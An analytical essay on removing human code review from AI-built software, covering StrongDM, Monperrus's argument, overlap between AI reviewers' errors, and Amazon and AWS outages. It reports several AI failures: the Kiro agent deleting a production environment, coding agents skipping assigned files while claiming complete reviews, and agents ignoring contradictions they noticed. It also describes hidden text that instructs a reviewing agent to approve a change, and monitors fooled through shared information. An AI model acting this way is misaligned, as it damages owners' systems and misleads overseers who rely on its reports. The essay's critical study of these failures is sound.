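The same critique describes a gap in accountability. If a fault that no human saw lets an intruder in, the blame could fall on the three engineers, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product. A customer who asks how the vendor checked the software might hear that its satisfaction score passed a threshold, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score. Vendors of AI-built products still use the "as is" contract terms they used when engineers reviewed every line. StrongDM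 could in principle offer a warranty tied to its scores. The critique suggests that firms avoid such warranties because insurers have no category for this kind of software and investors would see the warranty as extra liability.

### What StrongDM has reported, and what happened next

When Willison visited in October 2025, three months after the team formed, the team already had a working coding agent, copies of half a dozen services and many simulated testers. It later released a system for storing AI conversation histories, with about 32,000 lines of code that anyone can inspect. This is good evidence that three people can produce a lot of software quickly without writing it by hand.

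McCarthy's account offers little evidence about reliability. It contains no defect rates, satisfaction scores or comparison with a team that reviews its code. It also omits the score at which the team considers a program ready and the number of faults that customers later found. Without that last figure, an outsider cannot estimate how many errors reach customers, however many scenarios the agents run.

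The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, has room for improvement. That is roughly $20,000 a month per engineer, and Willison doubts that many products earn enough to pay for it. McCarthy does not separate the cost of writing code from the cost of testing it, but thousands of test runs an hour must account for a good part of the total. StrongDM spent heavily on automated testing to replace human review, so a company that only removed its reviewers would be using a different and riskier method.

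The team did not stay together at StrongDM for long. The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). It is unclear whether Delinea still builds software this way. McCarthy has left and now runs a company called Diffusion, according to a speaker profile on the conference site Sched, which describes his new work as software factories for "high-consequence settings". Diffusion's *Build your company's software factory*, apparently from the same company, offers to work with experts from inside large firms and promises "humans and AI systems working through measurable workflows", with clear ownership and risk controls. That sounds less absolute than a ban on human review, though sales copy is weak evidence of how a company builds software.

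### Monperrus's case for ending human review

In June 2026, Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, made the general argument for StrongDM's second rule in *The End of Code Review*. Monperrus (2026) argues that having AI write code and people review it is a "dead end", because the review neither assures quality nor scales.

On quality, he argues that an AI model can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing subtle mistakes that nobody could spot without running the code or tracing how data moves through it. The reviewer approves the code because it looks right and the tests pass. On scale, he notes that developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and that a proposed change often waits more than a day for useful comments. Once AI produces changes faster than people can read them,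 he argues, the organisation loses both the speed of AI and the benefit of careful review.

He would have an independent agent review each change instead, calling in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change is especially risky. An agent can consider the whole file, its history and all the tests at once, and can fix faults as well as report them. He cites as evidence the results on SWE-bench, a test built from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. AI systems went from solving under 2% of its problems to over 70% in roughly two years.

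The argument about scale is stronger, because it follows from the arithmetic of review time regardless of how good the reviewers are. The argument about quality has much less support. Monperrus offers no new experiment, and for the claim that people rubber-stamp AI-written code he cites a 2015 Microsoft paper, "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs", published years before coding agents existed. The claim is disputable even for code that people wrote, since the older studies that Boehm and Basili summarised found that peer review caught a median of about 60% of defects. There is also some evidence against rubber-stamping. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated, so they were evidently asking for changes. The extra rounds also take time, which supports Monperrus's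 argument about scale.

The weakness of human reviewers also doesn't show that AI reviewers are strong. SWE-bench starts from a fault that somebody has already reported, whereas a reviewer has to notice one that nobody has mentioned. Repeated reviews by one model can also differ a great deal, although Monperrus calls agent reviews "deterministic", meaning that the same code gets the same review every time. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports that one batch of AI reviews found the planted defect in 15 of 24 attempts, while another batch with identical instructions found it in 20 of 24.

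Monperrus concedes several problems. An attacker can hide text in a proposed change that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it, and no complete defence exists. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook the kind of flaw that the writer tends to produce. He proposes requiring several different agents to agree and using models specialised in security. He would also keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, including "security-critical paths in regulated systems". StrongDM sells access controls to regulated businesses and would have many such paths, so its ban on human review goes further than Monperrus's argument supports.

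### When two checkers miss the same faults

How much a second checker helps depends on what it does with the faults that the first one missed:

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of the faults that got past the first, so together they miss 4%, or 40 out of 1,000 faulty changes. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second catches nothing new and together they still miss 20%, or 200. The organisation pays for two checks in both cases, and the two approvals look equally reassuring.

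*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured where real models fall between these extremes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. A new session of the same model, without the earlier conversation, found 56 of the 150 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models missed the same 65 errors, or 43% of the total, compared with an expected 36% if their misses were independent. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those Claude had missed.

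Claude's first review found 56 errors. A second review by Claude added only eight to that list, while one by GPT-5.4 added 29. This is not necessarily a reason to use a reviewer from a rival company, because GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors, nearly as many as the 82 found by one review from each model, and the difference could be chance. The experiment was small, and an automatic matching program decided which errors each review had found, so I trust that the overlap exists more than I trust its exact size.

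Song cites a 2025 analysis of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong answers. As models improve, each may make fewer mistakes, but a second model may become less useful for catching the ones that remain.

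Using a different model is only one way to make a check more independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer given only the code can only compare the code with itself, because it has no statement of what the program was supposed to do. If the writer misunderstood the task but wrote clean code, the reviewer has little reason to object.

Where checkers get their evidence can matter more than how many checkers there are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of information they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of legitimate payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes had to block 7.4% to be equally safe.

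By this standard StrongDM's design is better than an AI reviewer reading an AI writer's code. The judge compares the running program's behaviour with a scenario that the writer had no access to and that people helped to shape. The twins are a weaker part of the design. If Okta's documentation is wrong about what happens when an administrator deletes an account, the agents that write the software and the agents that build the twin may both copy the error. Every scenario would then pass until the software connects to the real Okta. Checking the twins against popular connection libraries should help, because other developers wrote those libraries to work with the real service. McCarthy gives no figure for how often a twin behaves differently from the original.

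### How well AI checks AI

Song's reviewers found fewer than half of the planted errors, but AI reviewers have caught nearly all the errors in other tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 12 current models reviewed pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one with a bug that a simulation had confirmed. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs.

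The hardware reviewers had to decide whether a design was faulty, while Song's reviewers had to find each of five errors, some of them omissions. Claude and GPT-5.4 found roughly half of the factual errors in a typical review but only about a fifth of the missing functions. To notice a missing function, a reviewer has to work out what should have been included rather than check a statement already in the text.

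The hardware reviewers had high detection rates, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. If a team made 1,000 changes a day and 20 were faulty, a reviewer that missed 3.5% of faults would let through fewer than one a day on average. If it also rejected 2% of the 980 good changes, it would send back about 20 of them, and at 59% it would send back 578. At the higher rate, agents in a closed loop would rewrite hundreds of good changes, which would cost money and might break some of them. If a person had to settle each dispute, people would again be doing most of the reviewing. Requiring several agents to agree on each change, as Monperrus proposes, increases the number of good changes rejected unless the agents wrongly reject the same ones. If two reviewers each independently reject 10% of good changes, together they reject 19%.

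An agent may also skip the check. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. So in more than half of all runs, somebody relying on the agent's report would have believed that it had read every file.

Adding more agents doesn't guarantee that one of them will flag a mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions. In 68 of them, the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven. Sometimes an agent noticed the problem and carried on. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed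 the error. Typically, the team changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief.

All of these runs failed, so they do not show how often agents catch mistakes in time. The researchers also had Claude label the runs, and no human checked the labels. Still, the pattern suggests that a useful AI reviewer would need the evidence that the other agents ignored and some way to make them correct the underlying mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading that evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, but they did not rerun any to test this.

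People have these problems too. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

### What happens after agents' code goes in

The most direct way to test human review would be to send half of a set of similar AI-written changes to a human reviewer and count the later failures in each half. No such experiment is available, but a large study examined what happened to AI-written changes after projects accepted them.

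In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tracked changes that five coding agents made to popular open-source projects. They used an AI judge, which they checked against human labels, to find later changes that repaired a specific earlier one within 30 days. In the period when they could compare agents with people, 3.7% of the agents' accepted changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39).

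That is a real difference but hardly a collapse in quality. The agents date from the first half of 2025, so today's would probably do better. The figures are minimums, because the study counted only faults that somebody noticed and repaired within 30 days in the same files.

The study's evidence on review is mixed. Across all projects, the agents' changes that later needed fixing had received slightly less review time and fewer review comments. Among changes to the same project, though, those with about ten times as many review comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Review is unlikely to have caused the faults, since difficult changes probably attract more comments and also break more often. If so, neither comparison isolates the effect of review.

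The agent that made the original change also wrote 70% of the fixes, and people wrote 27%. This is some evidence that unread code can be repaired, at least for faults small enough to fix within a month. The figures don't show who found the faults. It may have been people using the software.

### How often people are already out of the loop

StrongDM's ban on human review is unusual, but a lot of AI-written code in open-source software already goes without it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined projects that receive changes from both agents and people. About 71% of the agents' changes had some recorded review, but AI alone had reviewed 58% of those, and people alone only 8%. So roughly 70% of the agents' changes had no recorded human review, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. About a quarter of the comments people did leave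 on agents' changes were instructions to an agent.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a much lower figure, calculated for each project separately and then averaged across projects. On average, 34.5% of a project's accepted agent changes had gone in without human review, compared with 30.5% of its human-written ones. This method gives a small project as much weight as one with thousands of agent changes, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Human-written changes went unreviewed nearly as often as agent changes, which makes it harder to blame AI for the lack of review. It is also unclear what counts as human review, because if the agent is the author, the person who gave it the task and looked over the result could count as an independent reviewer.

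Other businesses that use AI agents seem to keep people more involved. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The other 26% may still have involved people, because a system can rely mainly on automatic evaluation while a person approves its riskier actions.

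Another result that they cite helps explain why many organisations stop short of removing humans entirely. Two AI systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to bring each up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and only 29.6% of the other's. Perhaps the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out in advance, so reviewers spent less time on work that was already right. An organisation that chose between the two on accuracy alone could have ended up needing a third more human review.

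## Amazon's outages and the return of human approval

In early 2026, Amazon was adding human approvals while StrongDM was publicising a way to build software without human review. A service at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had gone down in December 2025 while an AI agent was working on it, and a series of outages hit Amazon's retail site in March. Amazon disputes much of what the press reported about AI's role in these failures, but there is less dispute about which checks were missing.

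### The Kiro incident

Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025, can change running systems as well as write code. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* summarises what four people told the Financial Times about the December incident. Engineers let Kiro make changes to a system, and it planned to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

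The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon said the failure affected one of its two regions in mainland China and that no customers contacted it about the interruption, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. The failure was far smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025, which had a different cause.

Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. The engineer in this case had broader permissions than lower-ranking staff, and Amazon's systems gave Kiro the same permissions because they treated it as an extension of the engineer. Kiro could therefore make the change without the usual approvals.

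Amazon blamed "user error", a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* reported that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action by default, though users can configure which actions it may take. Amazon's public statements don't make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion and missed the error, or had switched off the authorisation requests, which would have closed the loop by removing the human. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that the loop was closed.

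The broad permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But a company often gives an experienced engineer broad permissions because it trusts the engineer to use them sparingly, and it may not have the same reason to trust an agent working through the engineer's account.

Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. Approving access is also a weaker check than approving each action, because an agent can take many actions once it has access.

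The Financial Times reported a second incident involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### The retail outages

Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Details of two of them come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised.

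On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. The incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and the documents listed Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as a contributing cause. On 5 March, the site failed for about six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. Somebody had deployed a change to production without following the formal documentation and approval process.

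Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Some coverage, including the headline of Roytburg's article, linked this advice to the crash of the whole site. Amazon did not say which incident it meant, but the documents mention Q only in connection with 2 March. The outage that lost more than 50 times as many orders followed a change that skipped an approval step and, if both accounts are correct, had nothing to do with AI.

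The wiki incident suggests that having a human in the loop is not enough. An engineer stood between the AI tool and the live system, and passed the tool's mistake on. A second reviewer who consulted the same wiki might have done the same. Amazon maintained that the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. That explains why the damage was so large, but the engineer's mistake began with the tool's advice.

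### The disputed approval rule

On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology staff discussed the outages at a meeting. The Financial Times reported on the meeting and on internal documents prepared for it, and Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, set its report beside Amazon's reply. The main disagreements, including the one over Kiro, are these:

| Question | Reports based on staff and internal documents | Amazon's reply |
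|---|---|---|
| Why did Cost Explorer fail? | Engineers let Kiro act without intervention | An engineer's role had overly broad permissions; AI was involved by coincidence |
| Did AI contribute to the retail incidents? | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a "trend of incidents" | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Must senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff? | Yes, under a new rule | No |
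| What was the meeting? | A mandatory "deep dive" into the outages | A regular weekly operations review |

According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the document for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing admission. Amazon said the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims.

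Others have since repeated the reported rule about senior engineers. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, for example, presents the extra reviews as fact. Amazon specifically denies imposing a new approval requirement on engineers for using AI tools, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. There is better evidence for a broader rule that applies whether or not anyone used AI. Amazon could have introduced that rule and its denial would still be true.

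### What "controlled friction" costs

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's retail infrastructure, told staff that temporary safety practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. According to NDTV, this "code safety reset" was to last 90 days and cover about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before making a change, and had to use an internal documentation and approval tool and an automated system that enforced Amazon's reliability rules.

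In part, the reset made it harder to skip a check that Amazon already considered basic, the requirement that two people authorise changes. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an extract from Business Insider's report, mentions that some failures occurred where this requirement was missing or had been bypassed.

Requiring a second approval takes up another reviewer's time and delays the change. Suppose each reviewer independently takes two hours half the time and six hours otherwise, so the average wait for one approval is four hours. If two reviewers work at the same time, both finish in two hours only a quarter of the time, and the average wait rises to five hours (¼ × 2 + ¾ × 6). If they work one after the other, it rises to eight.

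Amazon could reasonably accept this delay on systems where one bad change might lose millions of orders, and limiting the rule to 335 systems avoided slowing changes to the rest. But unless the rules exempt emergencies, an engineer who finds the fault during an outage needs two approvals to fix it, which could delay the repair.

Review also does not contain the errors it misses. Treadwell described changes with a "high blast radius", which spread widely because the software that distributes them lacked suitable safeguards. In other cases, corrupted data took hours to repair. Releasing a change to a small share of customers first would limit the damage from an error that review missed, whoever wrote the change.

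Treadwell presented the extra approvals as a stopgap while Amazon invested in "deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning fixed automatic rules and checks by AI agents. It is unclear whether the approvals ended after 90 days.

### How Amazon's Kiro team now divides the work

The team that builds Kiro later described involving people more selectively. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a developer on the team, describes an agent that investigates alarms in the systems that run Kiro. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, so it cannot delete anything. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended action in under 14 minutes. The on-call engineer read them and decided what to do.

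This design removes people from the investigation, where 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and keeps them for the decision that follows. It would have prevented the agent from doing what Kiro did in December. It does not protect against bad advice, because an engineer woken at night may accept a well-written but wrong diagnosis. The team stores engineers' corrections for later sessions, and the agent corrects documentation that has misled it, which could help with outdated wikis. Somarouthu does not report how often the diagnoses are wrong, and Amazon sells the product the agent runs on.

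*One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that a single engineer on Kathy Kam's team may have as many as 50 agents running at once. An engineer cannot closely check all the work of that many agents, so the team needs a way to decide what deserves attention. Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, sorts decisions by how hard they are to undo. Amazon calls an easily reversible decision a "two-way door" and one that is hard to reverse a "one-way door". The team moves quickly on optional extensions to Kiro but takes more care over how Kiro's memory works, because customers come to rely on it.

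The method depends on sorting decisions correctly. Cost Explorer was a minor service, but deleting its environment caused a long interruption. An agent that treats a deletion as a two-way door because it can recreate the environment may overlook the hours of interruption before the environment is restored.

### Targets, job cuts and the people left to review

Amazon was pressing its developers to use AI when these incidents occurred. It set a goal for 80% of them to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In a Guardian article reposted on Nexa, a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin, Amazon said it does not "mandate" the use of AI tools. A company can track a target without requiring anyone to meet it, but engineers may still feel required to use the tools if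 their managers watch the figures.

A target of this kind is a proxy measure that counts AI use whether or not the result is good, and it gives nobody a reason to slow down and check. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Amazon has since revised its guidelines for engineers to put results for customers above how much AI they use.

Amazon also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reported that developers told the Financial Times critical incidents had become more common since the cuts, and that Amazon denied any connection. Quinn (2026) points out in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that mandatory peer review needs the people Amazon had been laying off. Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills and often criticizes Amazon's public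 relations, but the point about staffing follows from simple arithmetic. Requiring two reviews per change instead of one doubles the review work, and having fewer engineers further increases each person's share.

The timing only partly supports the idea that job cuts caused the outages. Treadwell dated the trend to the third quarter of 2025, before either round of job cuts. Kiro launched in that quarter, so the dates fit the spread of AI tools better, but many other things at Amazon will have changed that summer. Most of those cut in October were middle managers, according to Roytburg, and it is unclear how many of those who left had reviewed code.

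### Why the outages give no error rate

Software teams measure reliability with the change failure rate:

change failure rate = changes that cause a failure in production ÷ all changes released

The reports describe a handful of failures, but not how many changes Amazon released or how many of them involved AI, so they don't show whether AI-assisted changes fail more often. Suppose one of the four high-severity incidents in March came from an AI-assisted change. AI-assisted changes would have failed three times as often as the rest if they made up 10% of all changes, but one-twelfth as often if they made up 80%. The target for weekly use doesn't show what the share was, because a developer who uses AI once a week might use it for one change or for all of them.

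The lack of figures weakens both Amazon's defence and the case against it. Amazon said it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. When The Register asked in March whether it stood by this, Amazon said it did but supplied no data that would let outsiders check, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Anyone compiling such data would also have to decide what counts as AI-assisted. Amazon's emphasis on "AI-written code" leaves out changes that an engineer types in on an AI's advice.

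The number of faults depends on how many changes a team makes as well as on the failure rate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that in open-source projects, later fixes followed 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's. At those rates, a team that went from 1,000 human changes to 2,000 agent changes would go from 23 fixes to 74. Most such faults are far too small to take down a website, so the calculation does not predict Amazon's outages.

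Amazon has published more about speed than about reliability. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), by an AWS engineer, describes a pilot with 50 teams in which those that deliberately changed how they worked had larger gains in deployment frequency. Faster coding also shifted the bottleneck towards review and decision-making. The deployment gains don't show whether reliability improved, because a team can deploy more often while its failure rate rises, falls or stays the same.

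Kam's team tracks rollbacks, changes that engineers reverse after release, because staff can inflate counts of code written or changes proposed. Dividing rollbacks by releases would give something close to a change failure rate. Rollback counts can mislead too, since a team with good monitoring may reverse a bad change within minutes while another leaves it running for a week. Measuring how long each fault stayed live would help tell those teams apart.

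## Amazon's automated internet traffic system and the outage of October 2025

The AWS outage of October 2025 began in conventional software, not AI, and Amazon had not recently removed a human reviewer from it. The software had run as a closed loop for years. It maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many companies and much of AWS itself depend. Late on 19 October, it deleted every address under DynamoDB's main name in Northern Virginia and could not put them back. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and British taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's website, according to Gergely, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

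### Why nobody approves each update

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into the numeric addresses that computers use to reach each other. A program that uses DynamoDB first looks up DynamoDB's address in DNS. If DNS returns no address, the program cannot connect, even if every DynamoDB machine is working.

Services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records to manage the traffic in each region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The records direct customers to load balancers, which spread requests across many servers. AWS has to change them whenever it adds capacity, hardware fails or traffic needs to move. If 200,000 records each changed once a week and a person needed one minute to approve each change, the approvals would fill about 83 full-time jobs. Customers' requests would also keep going to failed hardware until somebody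 approved the update.

However, most updates could safely take hours, according to a talk on the outage by DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard at AWS's re:Invent conference (Kazuya posted a machine transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Howard said that these updates came from adding capacity or moving traffic in bulk. AWS could in principle have people approve them, but that would probably not have caught the fault behind this outage.

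### How the addresses disappeared

The system's planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Three programs called enactors apply the plans by changing the DNS records. They run in separate groups of data centres and do the same work, so updates can continue if one group fails. A lock lets only one enactor at a time change the records for a given name, and the others wait and try again.

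On 19 October, the system failed in five steps:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it. It then failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind.
2. The planner kept writing newer plans. A second enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second enactor started a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
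4. At about the same time, the delayed enactor applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main name, overwriting the newer plan. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in force. Every address under the name disappeared.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Nothing in Amazon's account suggests that either plan was wrong when the planner produced it, so a person checking plans one by one would have had no reason to reject them. Human approval might still have prevented the outage by slowing the planner down. Howard said the fault would never have come to light if the system had produced fewer plans. But a timer could slow the planner just as well and would cost almost nothing.

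Checks before the outage would also have been unlikely to catch the fault. Howard said that a test could run a million times without producing this sequence of events. After the outage, his team built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was sound. Small, later changes to the code had introduced the fault, so even a perfect review of the design would have missed it.

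### Why people had to repair it

The empty record should have been replaced quickly, because the enactors constantly apply new plans. But each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that engineers could go back to it, and DNS accepted either both changes or neither. Since the plan in force no longer existed, the enactors had nothing to point to, and every update failed.

Lorin Hochstein's post *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), on his blog Surfing Complexity, points out that AWS had added each of the mechanisms involved to improve reliability. The extra enactors protected against hardware failure, the lock made the system easier to understand, and the clean-up stopped old records from piling up. All-or-nothing updates prevented half-finished changes, and the saved pointer let AWS quickly return to an earlier plan. AWS had prepared for several kinds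 of failure, but not for the combination that occurred.

The engineers had rehearsed for a halt in DNS updates, but many of their repair tools relied on the broken enactors. They sped up the recovery by fixing some of those tools first. The plans also had long random identifiers, which work for software but are hard for a tired person to tell apart at night.

### From a DNS fault to a 14-hour outage

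| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm, 19 October | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 am, 20 October | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the DNS records |
| 5:28 am | AWS can start new virtual servers again, with limits |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover in the load balancers |
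| 10:36 am | New virtual servers get network connections at normal speed |
| 2:20 pm | AWS declares the event over |

Engineers fixed the original fault after two hours and 37 minutes by restoring the DNS records, but the whole event lasted more than 14 hours.

The longest delays involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Servers already running were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones. The program that manages the physical machines has to check each of them every few minutes, and the check depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the machines' registrations with the program gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to register all the machines again, but there were so many that the registrations expired before it could finish. It then queued more attempts, which added to the load. AWS had no established procedure for this situation,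 and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program.

Another closed loop then made the outage worse. AWS's load balancers automatically stop using servers that fail a health check. They began checking new servers whose network connections were not ready, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the checks. The automation kept removing equipment and putting it back, and the extra work slowed the health checks. Eventually the system took whole groups of working load balancers out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought all the healthy equipment back into use.

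One long outage can account for most of a service's downtime over several years. In InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, the consultant Roman Siewko puts availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in the last year, out of about 22 hours in all five. These figures can't show whether human approval would have improved availability, because nobody ran a comparable system with it.

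### Switching the automation off and on again

By 5:38 am, AWS had disabled the planner and the enactors worldwide. The engineers did not yet know exactly what had gone wrong, but they knew it could happen in any region. Disabling the automation was safe because DNS keeps returning the last addresses it received. AWS temporarily could not add capacity automatically, but Howard said it could manage without doing so.

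According to Kazuya's transcript, the team had a tested fix by 22 October and installed it in the first region on 24 October. The automation was running everywhere again by 28 October, about eight days after AWS had turned it off.

In a larger change that will take longer, AWS is dividing DynamoDB into separate units called cells, each with its own DNS name, planner and enactors, so that one bad update cannot cut off a whole region. Customers have to update their software before AWS can finish the work. Howard's team has also considered a slow lane for routine changes and a fast lane for emergencies, but the fast lane would rarely be used, so engineers might discover during an emergency that it does not work.

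No outage on the same scale appears to have happened since. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the AWS outages on its list to drone strikes in the Middle East and a cooling failure in the eastern United States. But a year without a repeat is weak evidence that the fix works, because the old system had also run for years before it failed.

### Limiting how fast a system can change things

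AWS also planned a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It is unclear whether AWS has since introduced it. The reason for such a limit is simple:

damage = rate of change × time until somebody stops it

A human reviewer tries to prevent bad changes altogether, while a rate limit lets some through but gives people time to stop them.

A failure at the internet company Cloudflare shows how much the rate can matter. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task meant to remove customers' blocks of internet addresses at their request. Staff had done this by hand, and Cloudflare automated it because it considered manual changes risky. The task sent a request with an empty value, which another program treated as a request for every customer's blocks, and the task began deleting them all.

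It gradually withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks over 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. At that rate, it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. If it had withdrawn them all at once, the engineer could not have saved any. Cloudflare now plans an automatic cut-off for changes that happen too quickly or too broadly.

Unlike Amazon, Cloudflare had just removed people from the task that failed. Someone handling one customer's request by hand would have had little reason to delete a thousand other customers' addresses. But people can also make large mistakes. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an employee following an established procedure in 2017 mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended. AWS's main storage service in Northern Virginia took more than four hours to recover fully. AWS then made the tool remove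 servers more slowly and stopped it from taking any part of the system below its minimum capacity, which protects against mistakes by both people and programs.

In October 2025, a single deletion removed every address for DynamoDB's name at once. A rule that the name must always have at least one working address would have blocked it. A speed limit would have been less useful, because the addresses all disappeared in one step. Limits can also do harm when the failures are real. If half the servers in a group have failed, a load balancer that may remove only a few at a time will keep sending customers to broken ones.

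Clean-up tasks need such limits more than most because they delete things. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) calls clean-up inherently dangerous, because people are often only fairly sure that nobody still needs what they are removing.

### Should AI agents respond to outages first?

The October outage set off hundreds of alarms for the DynamoDB team responsible. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers took 15 minutes to find it. An AI agent could probably have read all the alarms much faster, though that would have saved at most a tenth of the time it took to restore the DNS records.

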